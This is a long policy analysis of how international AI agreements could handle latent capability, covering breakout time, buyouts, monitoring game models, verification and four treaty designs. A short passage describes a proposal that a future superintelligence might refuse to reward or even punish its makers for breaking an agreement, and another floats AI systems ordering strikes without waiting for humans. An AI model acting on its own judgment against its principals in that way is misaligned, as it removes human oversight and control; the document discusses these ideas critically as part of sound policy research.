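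Requiring a state to repay if it breaks the agreement is another way to make a large early payment safe. In the example, a state that breaks out recovers value worth 58, so it would have to repay at least that much, about three-quarters of what it received. If it thought the others had only an even chance of collecting, the penalty would have to be about 117, more than the whole payment. The others would therefore want a deposit in advance, held outside the country. Holding a state's money abroad does make collection possible. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though Russia has kept fighting without the money.

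A treaty could also pay the state directly for breakout time, but a flat monthly rate would work badly. At 5 units a month, the state would lose about 6 by moving from no breakout time to 10.5 months, but gain about 34 by moving to 24. Its net gain would keep rising with longer breakout times because its own losses level off while the payments do not. A better schedule would pay the state the full value that its breakout time has for the others, minus a fixed 20.4, which is half of the largest joint gain. The state's net gain would then be 16 at six months, 20 at 10.5 months and 11 at 24. It would choose 10.5 months itself, and the others would not need to know how much it valued its latency.

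Such a schedule requires both sides to accept an estimate of the state's breakout time, and it gives the state a reason to appear further from breakout than it is. If the estimate relied on counting chips, the state could sell chips and keep its best engineers on permitted work.

Any schedule would need revision as costs fall. If methods improved threefold a year and chips were the only obstacle, breakout time under a fixed capability limit would fall from 10.5 months to 3.5 within a year. The promise would then be worth about 53 to the others, who would want to stop paying the agreed 79. Under a moving limit, breakout time might instead grow to 24 months. The state would then be giving up 86 in return for 79 and would want to leave.

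The parties could adjust the payment every year, or adjust the size of the cluster to keep the breakout time constant. Keeping it constant in the fixed-limit case would require the state to give up two-thirds of its chips in the first year. An automatic formula would be safer than annual negotiations, in which each side could threaten to walk out, but the parties would have to agree in advance on how to measure progress in methods. Published estimates of that progress differ so widely that the choice of measure could matter more than the price.

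### States that build latency in order to sell it

The Dutch research centre HCSS (2025) argues that the nuclear regime "rewards proliferators and imperils adherents", and cites Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran. An AI treaty that paid states to give up latent capability could draw the same complaint, because a country with no computing cluster would have nothing to give up and so would not be paid.

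The example gives a rough idea of the strength of the incentive. Suppose that a state is 24 months from a breakout. It could build a cluster that brought it to three months, then sign a deal that moved it back to 10.5. Being at three months instead of 24 is worth 64 to the state even without a deal. The deal adds half of the increase in joint gain, or about 8. If the cluster costs less than 64, the state would build it anyway, and if it costs more than 72, the state would not build it at all. The prospect of a buyout changes the state's decision only if the cluster costs between 64 and 72.

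The incentive is much stronger if the buyers misjudge the seller. The payment for moving from three months to 10.5 would be about 44. If a government had no use for frontier AI but could convince buyers that it did, it would profit from building any cluster that cost less than 44. Better inspections may not help, because they show what a state has built but not why. Benson and Wen (2012) compared models of nuclear development with and without inspections, and found that a state can't extort more through secrecy than it could under inspection.

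Paying each state before it builds would cost less per state. If the cluster cost 60, the government in the example would gain about 12 by building it and then selling part of its latency, so a payment of 13 at the start would be enough to stop it, compared with 44 later. But governments that never meant to build could ask for the same payment. Paying 13 to each of thirty governments would cost 390, far more than the 88 needed for two late buyouts. Volpe recognised a high risk of this kind of moral hazard in his own proposal.

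AI access may be an exception because a developer can serve one more country at little extra cost. The larger powers could offer it to every state that renounced frontier AI and reserve large payments for the few whose latent capability justified them. States without clusters would then get something for signing, though states with large clusters would still get more.

The buyers could also set a cut-off date and refuse to pay for anything built after it. A similar rule in climate policy only partly worked. From the mid-2000s, a United Nations scheme let refrigerant factories, mostly in China and India, earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more per tonne than carbon dioxide. Only factories that had been running for at least three years by the end of 2004 qualified, so nobody could build a new one for the credits. But some existing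 factories produced more of the gas when they could claim credits for it, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. An AI treaty would therefore need to fix the number of chips it would pay for as well as the date. Governments that had planned to buy clusters later would object that the date rewarded whoever bought first, much as India has long objected to the 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

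## Calculating how much latency an agreement can bear

In the bargaining example, the other parties paid for time to notice a breakout and act on it. How much time they need depends on how fast they are, so the same cluster could be tolerable under one agreement and too dangerous under another. They can stop a breakout only if

detection delay + response delay < breakout time

Detection delay is the time from the start of the breakout until the other parties learn of it. Response delay is the time they then need to act effectively, for instance by cutting off chips or restarting their own development. They must detect the breakout within the response window, which is breakout time minus response delay. American negotiators followed the same logic when they wanted Iran to be a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb.

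The table works the rule for three agreements, using invented delays in months.

| | Slow breakout | Fast breakout | Fast breakout, prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Response delay | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Response window | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Detection delay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time to spare | 5 | −1 | 2 |

In the second agreement, the others learn of the breakout in month three and their response takes effect in month seven, a month after the forbidden model is built. The inspectors in the third agreement are just as slow, but the governments settled their response in advance.

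The rule can also give a limit in chips. Suppose detection takes three months and response takes four, the treaty limit is 10^27 FLOP, and a practised team uses three times the compute of the final run. The team would need about 326,000 H100s to finish in those seven months, so the agreement can bear any smaller cluster. If the other parties could respond in one month, it could bear clusters of up to about 570,000. If the treaty limits capability instead of compute, and the compute needed to reach that capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster it can bear falls from 326,000 H100s to 109,000 after one year and 36,000 after two.

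The calculations so far treat the detection delay as known, but inspectors might find a breakout on the first day or never. Suppose their chance of finding it is the same each month until they do, and they take three months on average. They would then find it in time in 93% of cases under the first agreement, 49% under the second and 81% under the third. To reach 81% under the second agreement through better inspection alone, governments would have to cut the average detection delay from three months to 1.2. Governments therefore also have to decide how large a chance of failure they will accept, and what they will give up to reduce it.

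### How fast a follower catches up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that decision in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model is meant to test proposals such as AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan's model has a leader and a follower, and both promise to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research.

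If the follower cheats, it advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. The follower learns less as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the gap is G, the follower's own research covers a units a month, and learning closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

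Suppose a leader stops when a follower is 100 units behind. The follower's own research covers 3.4 units a month, and learning from the leader closes another 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. It starts at 16.6 units a month, and at that speed it would catch up in six months. But it learns less as the gap shrinks, so after six months it still has 31 units to go, and it needs twelve months in all. A leader that stops is therefore safe for longer than its six-month lead suggests, as long as the follower depends heavily on copying.

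Gan's full version also lets the follower's research speed up as its models improve and its compute grows. It starts with the same six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. For the model to fit these values, the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from the leader.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

The second half of the model is a game in which each government chooses whether to keep its promise. Each outcome has an invented value.

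| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both pause | C = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | B = 3.2 |
| Both race | R = 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other breaks out | S = 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs by assigning a value of 1 to surviving and 4 to controlling what happens afterwards. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8. So C is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and B is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

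Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.0. With inspections, a country that breaks out risks detection, after which its rival restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. If inspectors would make m findings a month on average and the response window is w months, the cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). It has no reason to cheat if

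3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

A cheater gains only 0.7 by escaping and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it, so a 32% risk of being caught is enough to deter it. The chance of escape can therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. This requires a monitoring rate m of at least ξ/w, where w is the length of the window and ξ, which Gan calls the breakout temptation, is ln((B − R)/(C − R)) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, about 0.032 findings a month are enough, so inspectors who would need 31 months on average to discover a breakout could still deter one.

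Governments also have to be willing to pay for the inspections. Each pays η = 27 for every unit of m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions together are

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a breakout would leave the rival less time than that, deterring it would take more than the agreement is worth to the two governments.

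### Why the agreement runs out

Gan assumes that both countries keep buying chips during the pause, for customers and for safety research, so compute doubles every six months. Because four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, the potential speed of research doubles every year. Neither country's AI becomes more capable during the pause, but a follower that cheats in the second year has more chips and catches up faster.

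| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and the agreement no longer holds after that. Someone watching only the two countries' best models would see no change during that time.

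How long cooperation holds depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it holds until month 31.8, so close to the end of the planned 36-month pause that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, cooperation never starts. The table assumes that the leader can restart at once. If restarting takes one month, cooperation holds only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Cooperation also holds only until month 10.9 if the leader can restart at once but compute doubles every three months instead of six.

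The two countries can make the agreement last longer by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Governments are then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspections, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

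The agreement ends sooner if the rivals are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much at the original cost. If the two are also equal in capability, the outcome depends on how long a lead a cheater needs for it to be decisive. If it needs 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if it needs only six, the agreement never starts. A deal between a great power and a country with far fewer chips should therefore be easier to sustain than one between Washington and Beijing.

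That advantage could disappear if only the smaller country stops. In Gan's model nobody makes AI more capable during the pause, so a cheater has no new methods to learn from. A state that renounced a fixed level of capability while others carried on could use their better methods. If its breakout time started at 12 months and those methods cut it to a third each year, it would fall below 6.89 months after about half a year, even if the state bought no chips.

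### What the model can't settle

The most worrying result in the example is that, at the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, a government that tries one anyway succeeds 68% of the time. This doesn't matter if every government calculates as the model assumes, but it would matter a lot if one misjudged the odds or had a leader who valued winning more than Gan supposes. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month at the start, six times as many as deterrence requires. This would cost each country 5.2, when the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Even if each country spent all of that 1.5 on inspections, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time.

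The only penalty in the game is the return to a race, but adding others would help. If sanctions or the loss of an ally reduced a discovered cheater's payoff from 1.0 to zero, the breakout temptation would fall to 0.247 and the critical window to 4.4 months. The agreement would then last until about month 30. So the penalties that restrain exporters and close allies of the United States can make up for some of the time lost to latency.

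The payoffs are guesses. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the game assumes lower risks than the rest of the paper, where a full race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause that both sides keep has a 2.3% chance. With those higher figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather let the rival win than restart the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to be believable. By month 10.4, the window has shrunk too far. In a variant where full-speed development is much less dangerous, with a 25% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days. The main example's 18.9 months is therefore at the generous end of Gan's results.

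The model also needs the assumption that being overtaken is a disaster in itself. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats for the entire pause overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the last milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If only that milestone counted, the follower would gain nothing from cheating.

Gan models only two countries and assumes that their inspectors never raise false alarms and that they don't renegotiate. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, and false alarms would make it harder. The paper is also the work of one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and then checked the output. The most robust result is that the window shrinks while compute grows, which holds in every variation that starts with a window. The dates are less reliable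 because they depend on invented values.

### Whether to keep building chips during a pause

If growing compute shortens the window, governments could stop it from growing, but Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives a reason to hesitate. A developer whose compute grows during a pause moves faster once it resumes, so it spends less time with each dangerous intermediate model. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 19%. The advantage disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, because the developer is then holding a more dangerous model. The result also assumes that the risk of training a stronger model rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If very rapid progress is riskier than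 that, resuming with much more compute could be a mistake.

The researcher Tom Davidson has called such chips "dry tinder", according to *additional research for plan a*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project. If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly redirect them to the forbidden research. In the discussion of the post, the project answers that better methods, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, so a deal should let compute grow and hold back methods.

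The two sides worry about different cheaters. A secret project that hid its chips before the deal falls further behind as everyone else's stock grows, while a government that breaks out with its own declared chips gets stronger every month. Which danger is greater depends on whether inspectors can find hidden chips and how quickly others could react if a government seized the declared ones.

### How well anyone knows the delays

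Breakout time is the easiest of the three delays to estimate, at least on the day of signing, because the calculation can start from a count of chips. The estimate quickly becomes less reliable. For the 10,000-chip cluster considered earlier, published rates of progress in methods imply that a forbidden run one year later would take anywhere from five to 107 days.

Nobody has measured a detection delay for AI, because no inspectorate has looked for a secret training run. Researchers have instead listed verification methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28, including a group for finding covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Inspectors can use such a ranking to decide what to try first, but not to work out how many months they would need.

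Inspectors could detect a violation quickly at a site they already know. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors worked alongside a laboratory's staff, questioned them and checked the hardware, an unapproved run would be about as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off. This seems right for the large data centres that would hold most of the chips, but it hardly applies to a building that nobody has declared.

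*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for undeclared clusters, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small ones. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners would still work against small clusters. They would miss training spread over thousands of consumer devices, if that ever became practical, because chip records would not cover those machines.

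How long a hidden project would take depends on how many chips it had, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of that number span a wide range. A passage quoted in the discussion of *additional research for plan a* estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The group's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world in 2029, so China could divert between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. If everything worked the first time, the smaller stock would finish a 10^27 FLOP run in nearly four months and the larger one in eight days. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and much of the uncertainty remains.

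An agreement can compensate for an unknown detection delay by making a breakout take extremely long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends verification and enforcement that make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, because a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on the project and billions more on deceiving inspectors. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years, so inspectors could be slow to detect it. But if the limit is a fixed level of capability, methods that improve threefold each year would use up the hundredfold margin in a little over four years.

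Response delay gets the least attention of the three, and history suggests it can vary the most. The first UN sanctions on Iran came four years after its Natanz plant was exposed in 2002, while in June 2025 Israel attacked the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach. Israel could act that quickly because it had prepared for years and needed nobody's permission. If a treaty's members had to vote before acting, the delay might be closer to that of the UN sanctions.

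The calculation should also include the time officials need to agree on what they have found. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. A gap in a data centre's records might mean a forbidden run or a broken meter, and governments that want to avoid a quarrel will be slow to decide which.

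Existing arrangements between Washington and Beijing do little about any of this. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither their AI dialogue nor their channel for reporting incidents has any means of verification or enforcement. The channel might help them recognise an accident faster. Specialists from both countries have at least begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues use past cooperation to work out what the two governments could and could not verify.

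### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. More visits would have meant more certainty, but also more chances to spy. According to Daley, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

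A rough calculation shows why experts could not have settled it for them. Suppose there were fifty ambiguous tremors a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors who picked sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. Deterring a government with the payoffs in Gan's example takes a 32% risk of discovery, which would require sixteen visits. If satellites and spies could narrow the fifty tremors to ten, three visits would find the bomb 30% of the time and seven would find it 70% of the time. Whether three was too few depended on intelligence that neither government would have shown the other, and on how badly Moscow wanted to test.

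Negotiators for an AI treaty would face the same problem in deciding how many data centres to visit or what size of cluster to ignore. They could use a formula like Gan's to work out what follows from a given tolerance for failure, but somebody would have to choose the tolerance. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. They would then at least have that argument before a breach, when it doesn't delay the response.

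The two governments never settled the difference between three inspections and seven. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have needed the inspections. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

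## Four ways an agreement could treat latency

People who have drafted AI agreements disagree about whether to leave latent capability alone, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did with underground tests. Some would take most of it away, some would cap it, and some would spread it evenly among states. Others would let states keep all of it and threaten any state that used it.

### Suppressing latency

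The most detailed draft treaty, published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has fifteen articles. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

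Each member has 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so scattered small clusters would be of little use to a member trying to cheat. Members must update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

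The draft also restricts research on better training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

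The draft mainly suppresses secret capability and new methods, and leaves most declared hardware in place. Companies still own their chips, and large data centres stay where they are. Everyone may keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and may refine them a little. Factories may keep making AI chips, though the coalition can cap their output so that no member builds up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

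Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with so many chips could break out quickly. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in under six hours. Nobody can estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence, so the limit is deliberately low. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues argue that strong verification and the will to enforce it should be enough, and that dismantling the chips would deprive the world of the benefits of existing AI.

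Their reply is least convincing for the two countries that would run the coalition. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. No country can face more than twenty of these a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil, which a mid-sized member could not do. The United States and China would each still have their own spies and satellites.

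### Capping latency at two to three years

A cap lets a state keep any AI capability that would still leave it needing at least an agreed time, called the breakout time, to build a dangerous model. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked this way, and a proposal posted online in September 2026 applies the idea to a pause in frontier AI. It sets a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured from the best permitted model to one that could improve itself without human help or let someone carry out a biological attack.

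The limit on models has to be well below the dangerous level of capability, because permitted models help researchers build their successors. Developers would therefore cover the last fifth of the distance to that level faster than the fifth before it. Governments could also allow more capable models in exchange for fewer chips, since a strong permitted model with few chips might leave a state as far from danger as a weaker model with twice as many.

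The proposal includes a margin for error because AI progress is hard to predict. Governments need about a year to react, so a cap meant to keep a state three years from a forbidden model would still work if it achieved only one year, while a cap meant to keep it one year away would fail if it achieved only four months. If the danger line were at 10^27 FLOP and a practised team used three times that amount in total, a state three years away could hold about 63,000 H100s, and a state one year away about 190,000. If the forbidden model turned out to need only a third of the expected compute, the state with 63,000 would be one year away. If methods improved threefold a year, this would happen within a year of signing.

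Governments would therefore have to lower the cap whenever better methods leaked or somebody released an open-weight model above the limit, and it would be hard to persuade them to keep cutting back. The author thinks self-improving AI may be only one or two years away at the current pace, in which case a cap of two to three years would require developers to give up something on the day of signing. The author suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 Astra and of Anthropic's strongest models. Since developers could keep copies and open-weight models would remain available, governments would probably have to make up the difference by limiting chips, which inspectors can count. The idea looks more practical for a mid-sized state that has a cluster but no frontier model to delete.

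### Equal ability to resume

Thomas Schelling argued for a balance of latent capability in 1962, when Washington and Moscow were both officially proposing general disarmament. He pointed out that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, so each would still be deterred by the other's ability to rearm. Whether that kept the peace would depend on how much a head start was worth. Neither country would gain much by rearming first if the other could catch up in time, but if a lead of a few weeks could win a war, even a rumour of rearmament could set off a race. Schelling therefore thought it mattered more to balance the ability to rearm than to minimise it.

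Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is the closest AI equivalent. It would make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders. The United States and China would set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries would follow the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little real say.

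Because both great powers would be very close to superintelligence, Plan A also gives each a way to stop the other, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival government.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much chips built up during a pause would speed up a breakout. Plan A pauses progress in methods around 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times faster. If this would take a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat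 could also immediately use all the methods that companies had published and governments had banned. A head start of a few days might then be decisive, which is the situation Schelling wanted to avoid.

Plan A therefore relies on the threat to destroy compute, and Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks could also stop each side from punishing a cheat under Plan A, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would probably have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the cheat could rebuild quickly.

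China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each also has chips in storage that the other could not destroy. China has 8% of these stored chips and the United States has 80%. If both sides lost their data centres, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

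A government would have to be very afraid of superintelligence to accept such a loss. Suppose it valued its data centres at 100 and the harm from a catastrophe at 500. It would destroy the compute only if it thought this would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. A president who put that chance at 5% would therefore let the cheating continue, since destroying the compute could cut it by at most 5 points.

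Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without waiting for a human. That might remove doubts about a state's will to strike, but it would make false alarms more dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI breakout might be the conflicting judgements of a panel of experts. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Nuclear missiles on submarines discourage a first strike because they would survive it, but the data centres would not.

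The LessWrong critique also objects that Plan A has no rules for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. One Plan A author replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but a government about to put its data centres within a rival's reach would want to know how it could win a dispute without force.

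The bargain might fail before its treatment of latency mattered. Friedman argues that China would want Plan A for its open research and the time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would be least willing to grant. A deal that kept a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing. According to Friedman, Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3–15%, depending on the contributor, and estimates a 48% chance that such a deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments could reverse.

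Forethought would reverse the plan's priorities by holding chips steady and letting methods improve slowly. This order keeps more choices open, because building more chips later is easier than persuading governments to destroy chips they already have. The main drawbacks are that methods could leak to hidden projects and that models improved this way may reason in forms people cannot read. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A and is unsure which order is safer. The argument for limiting chips first is persuasive for a country that wants to keep its latent capability small.

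### Tolerating latency behind a threat

Governments could also let states keep all their chips, researchers and companies, and threaten to sabotage any state that tried to use them to bid for dominance. Under the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if these failed. Its proponents think great powers may already deter each other in this way without a treaty. They want to make this deterrence more stable with clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of MAIM, although Plan A deliberately makes both sides vulnerable, while MAIM relies on them already being so.

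Sabotage can delay a training run, but it can do little once the owners of a finished model have copied its weights elsewhere, because a file is even easier to hide than Iran's missing uranium. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful against a state that still needs many months of computing. If the state could finish in a few days, its rivals would have to attack before they were sure what it was doing.

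The threat would also be one-sided, because the great powers could destroy the cluster of the country of forty million, which could do little in return. The country would give up no chips or research at the signing, but a large order of new chips might look like a breakout and bring an attack. That risk would give its government a reason to hide its chips, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

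Agreed punishment could replace some of the bombing. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that governments and companies publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, with a penalty larger than the cheat's gain. The penalty has to exceed the gain when the chance of getting caught is low. By the arithmetic of Gan's game, a cheat with a 25% chance of being punished must stand to lose three times what it would gain by escaping.

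Manheim also counts on the future superintelligence itself to help enforce the agreement. If it shared human ideas of fairness and knew that its makers had broken a widely endorsed agreement, it might refuse to reward them, or even punish them. Its makers would struggle to hide the agreement from it, because its training data would mention the agreement so often.

An AI that obeyed its owners would ignore the agreement. Manheim replies that nobody should trust such a system, so a sensible government wouldn't build it. But a government might trust an obedient system more than one that judged the government's conduct. The idea also does nothing about a breakout that ends well short of superintelligence, as most breakouts past a fixed limit would. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives slightly, which seems right, since the parties would give up almost nothing by making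 it.

### How long the agreement lasts

A temporary agreement gives states a reason to keep latent capability that a permanent one does not. If a treaty will end in five years, each government wants to be able to resume development on the day it ends. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and its successor limited aircraft carriers, and in 1934 and 1935 Japan began building two naval support ships designed for quick conversion into carriers. Japan had by then given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936, and it later converted both ships.

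Finke surveyed how older treaties end and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly regulate how a single member may leave. He recommends that a limit on frontier AI last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These should cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they do agree, they would raise the compute limit in steps.

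Raising the limit in steps would let states get back into practice gradually, but they would need working chips to start with. A cluster that still had 62% of its chips after five years without replacements would have only 15% after twenty. A government would therefore have good reason to look after its cluster under a five-year agreement, but not under one lasting several decades. Ending a treaty would also depend on keeping some expertise. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their restrictions once safety researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. Those researchers would need to understand large models, and some of that knowledge would help a state build one.

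An end date also changes when cheating is worthwhile. Suppose a breakout takes one year and the agreement lasts five. A state that starts on the first day could have a forbidden model four years before others may legally resume, but one that starts in the last year gains nothing because its model would not be ready before the agreement ended. During that last year, inspectors would need to worry less about secret training and more about lawful preparations. If a late rush of chip orders gave one state a big advantage, the others might want to limit purchases until after the end date.

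Finke and the MIRI draft treat early withdrawal in opposite ways. Finke proposes four months' notice, which is shorter than in about seven in ten of the international agreements he compares it with. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty suddenly starts to catch up. If no outsider could do this, he would not include a right to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, so it could keep its latent capability only while it remained a member. North Korea, by contrast, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its plutonium programme intact. A departing government might refuse to give up its chips, since it would have just decided that it needed the freedom to use them. The other members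 could then sabotage, seize or bomb them under a separate article. Scher and colleagues also mention ways to avoid relying on the leaver's cooperation, including switches that let other members disable its chips, or placing important sites in third countries.

Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A should finish within a decade or two because arms control agreements tend to break down, the few chips that inspectors miss could eventually train a dangerous model, and ordinary research hardware might one day be enough to train one. If the 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment in ten years were spread evenly, it would be about 6% a year. A deal made in 2029 would then have a 23% chance of failing by 2033 and about a 50% chance by 2040. A later failure would also be worse under Plan A, where the stock of chips keeps growing, than under MIRI's draft, which can restrict chip production.

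The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What a state may keep | What has to hold | Main objection | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress (MIRI's draft) | Declared chips, existing models, small or approved training runs | Inspectors find hidden sites and research limits work | The chips that remain allow a quick breakout | No end date; a state that leaves gives up its chips |
| Cap (two to three years) | Chips and models that leave it far enough from danger | Governments can estimate breakout time | The estimate may be badly wrong, and the cap must keep falling | No end date; limits change with methods |
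| Equalize (Plan A) | Many chips, open research, companies near the frontier | Each side would destroy the other's compute | A lead of days could be decisive, and nobody might retaliate | A planned move to superintelligence around 2040 |
| Tolerate behind a threat (MAIM) | Everything it has | Rivals recognise a breakout and can sabotage it | There is no clear trigger, and copied weights survive | When the threat stops being believable |

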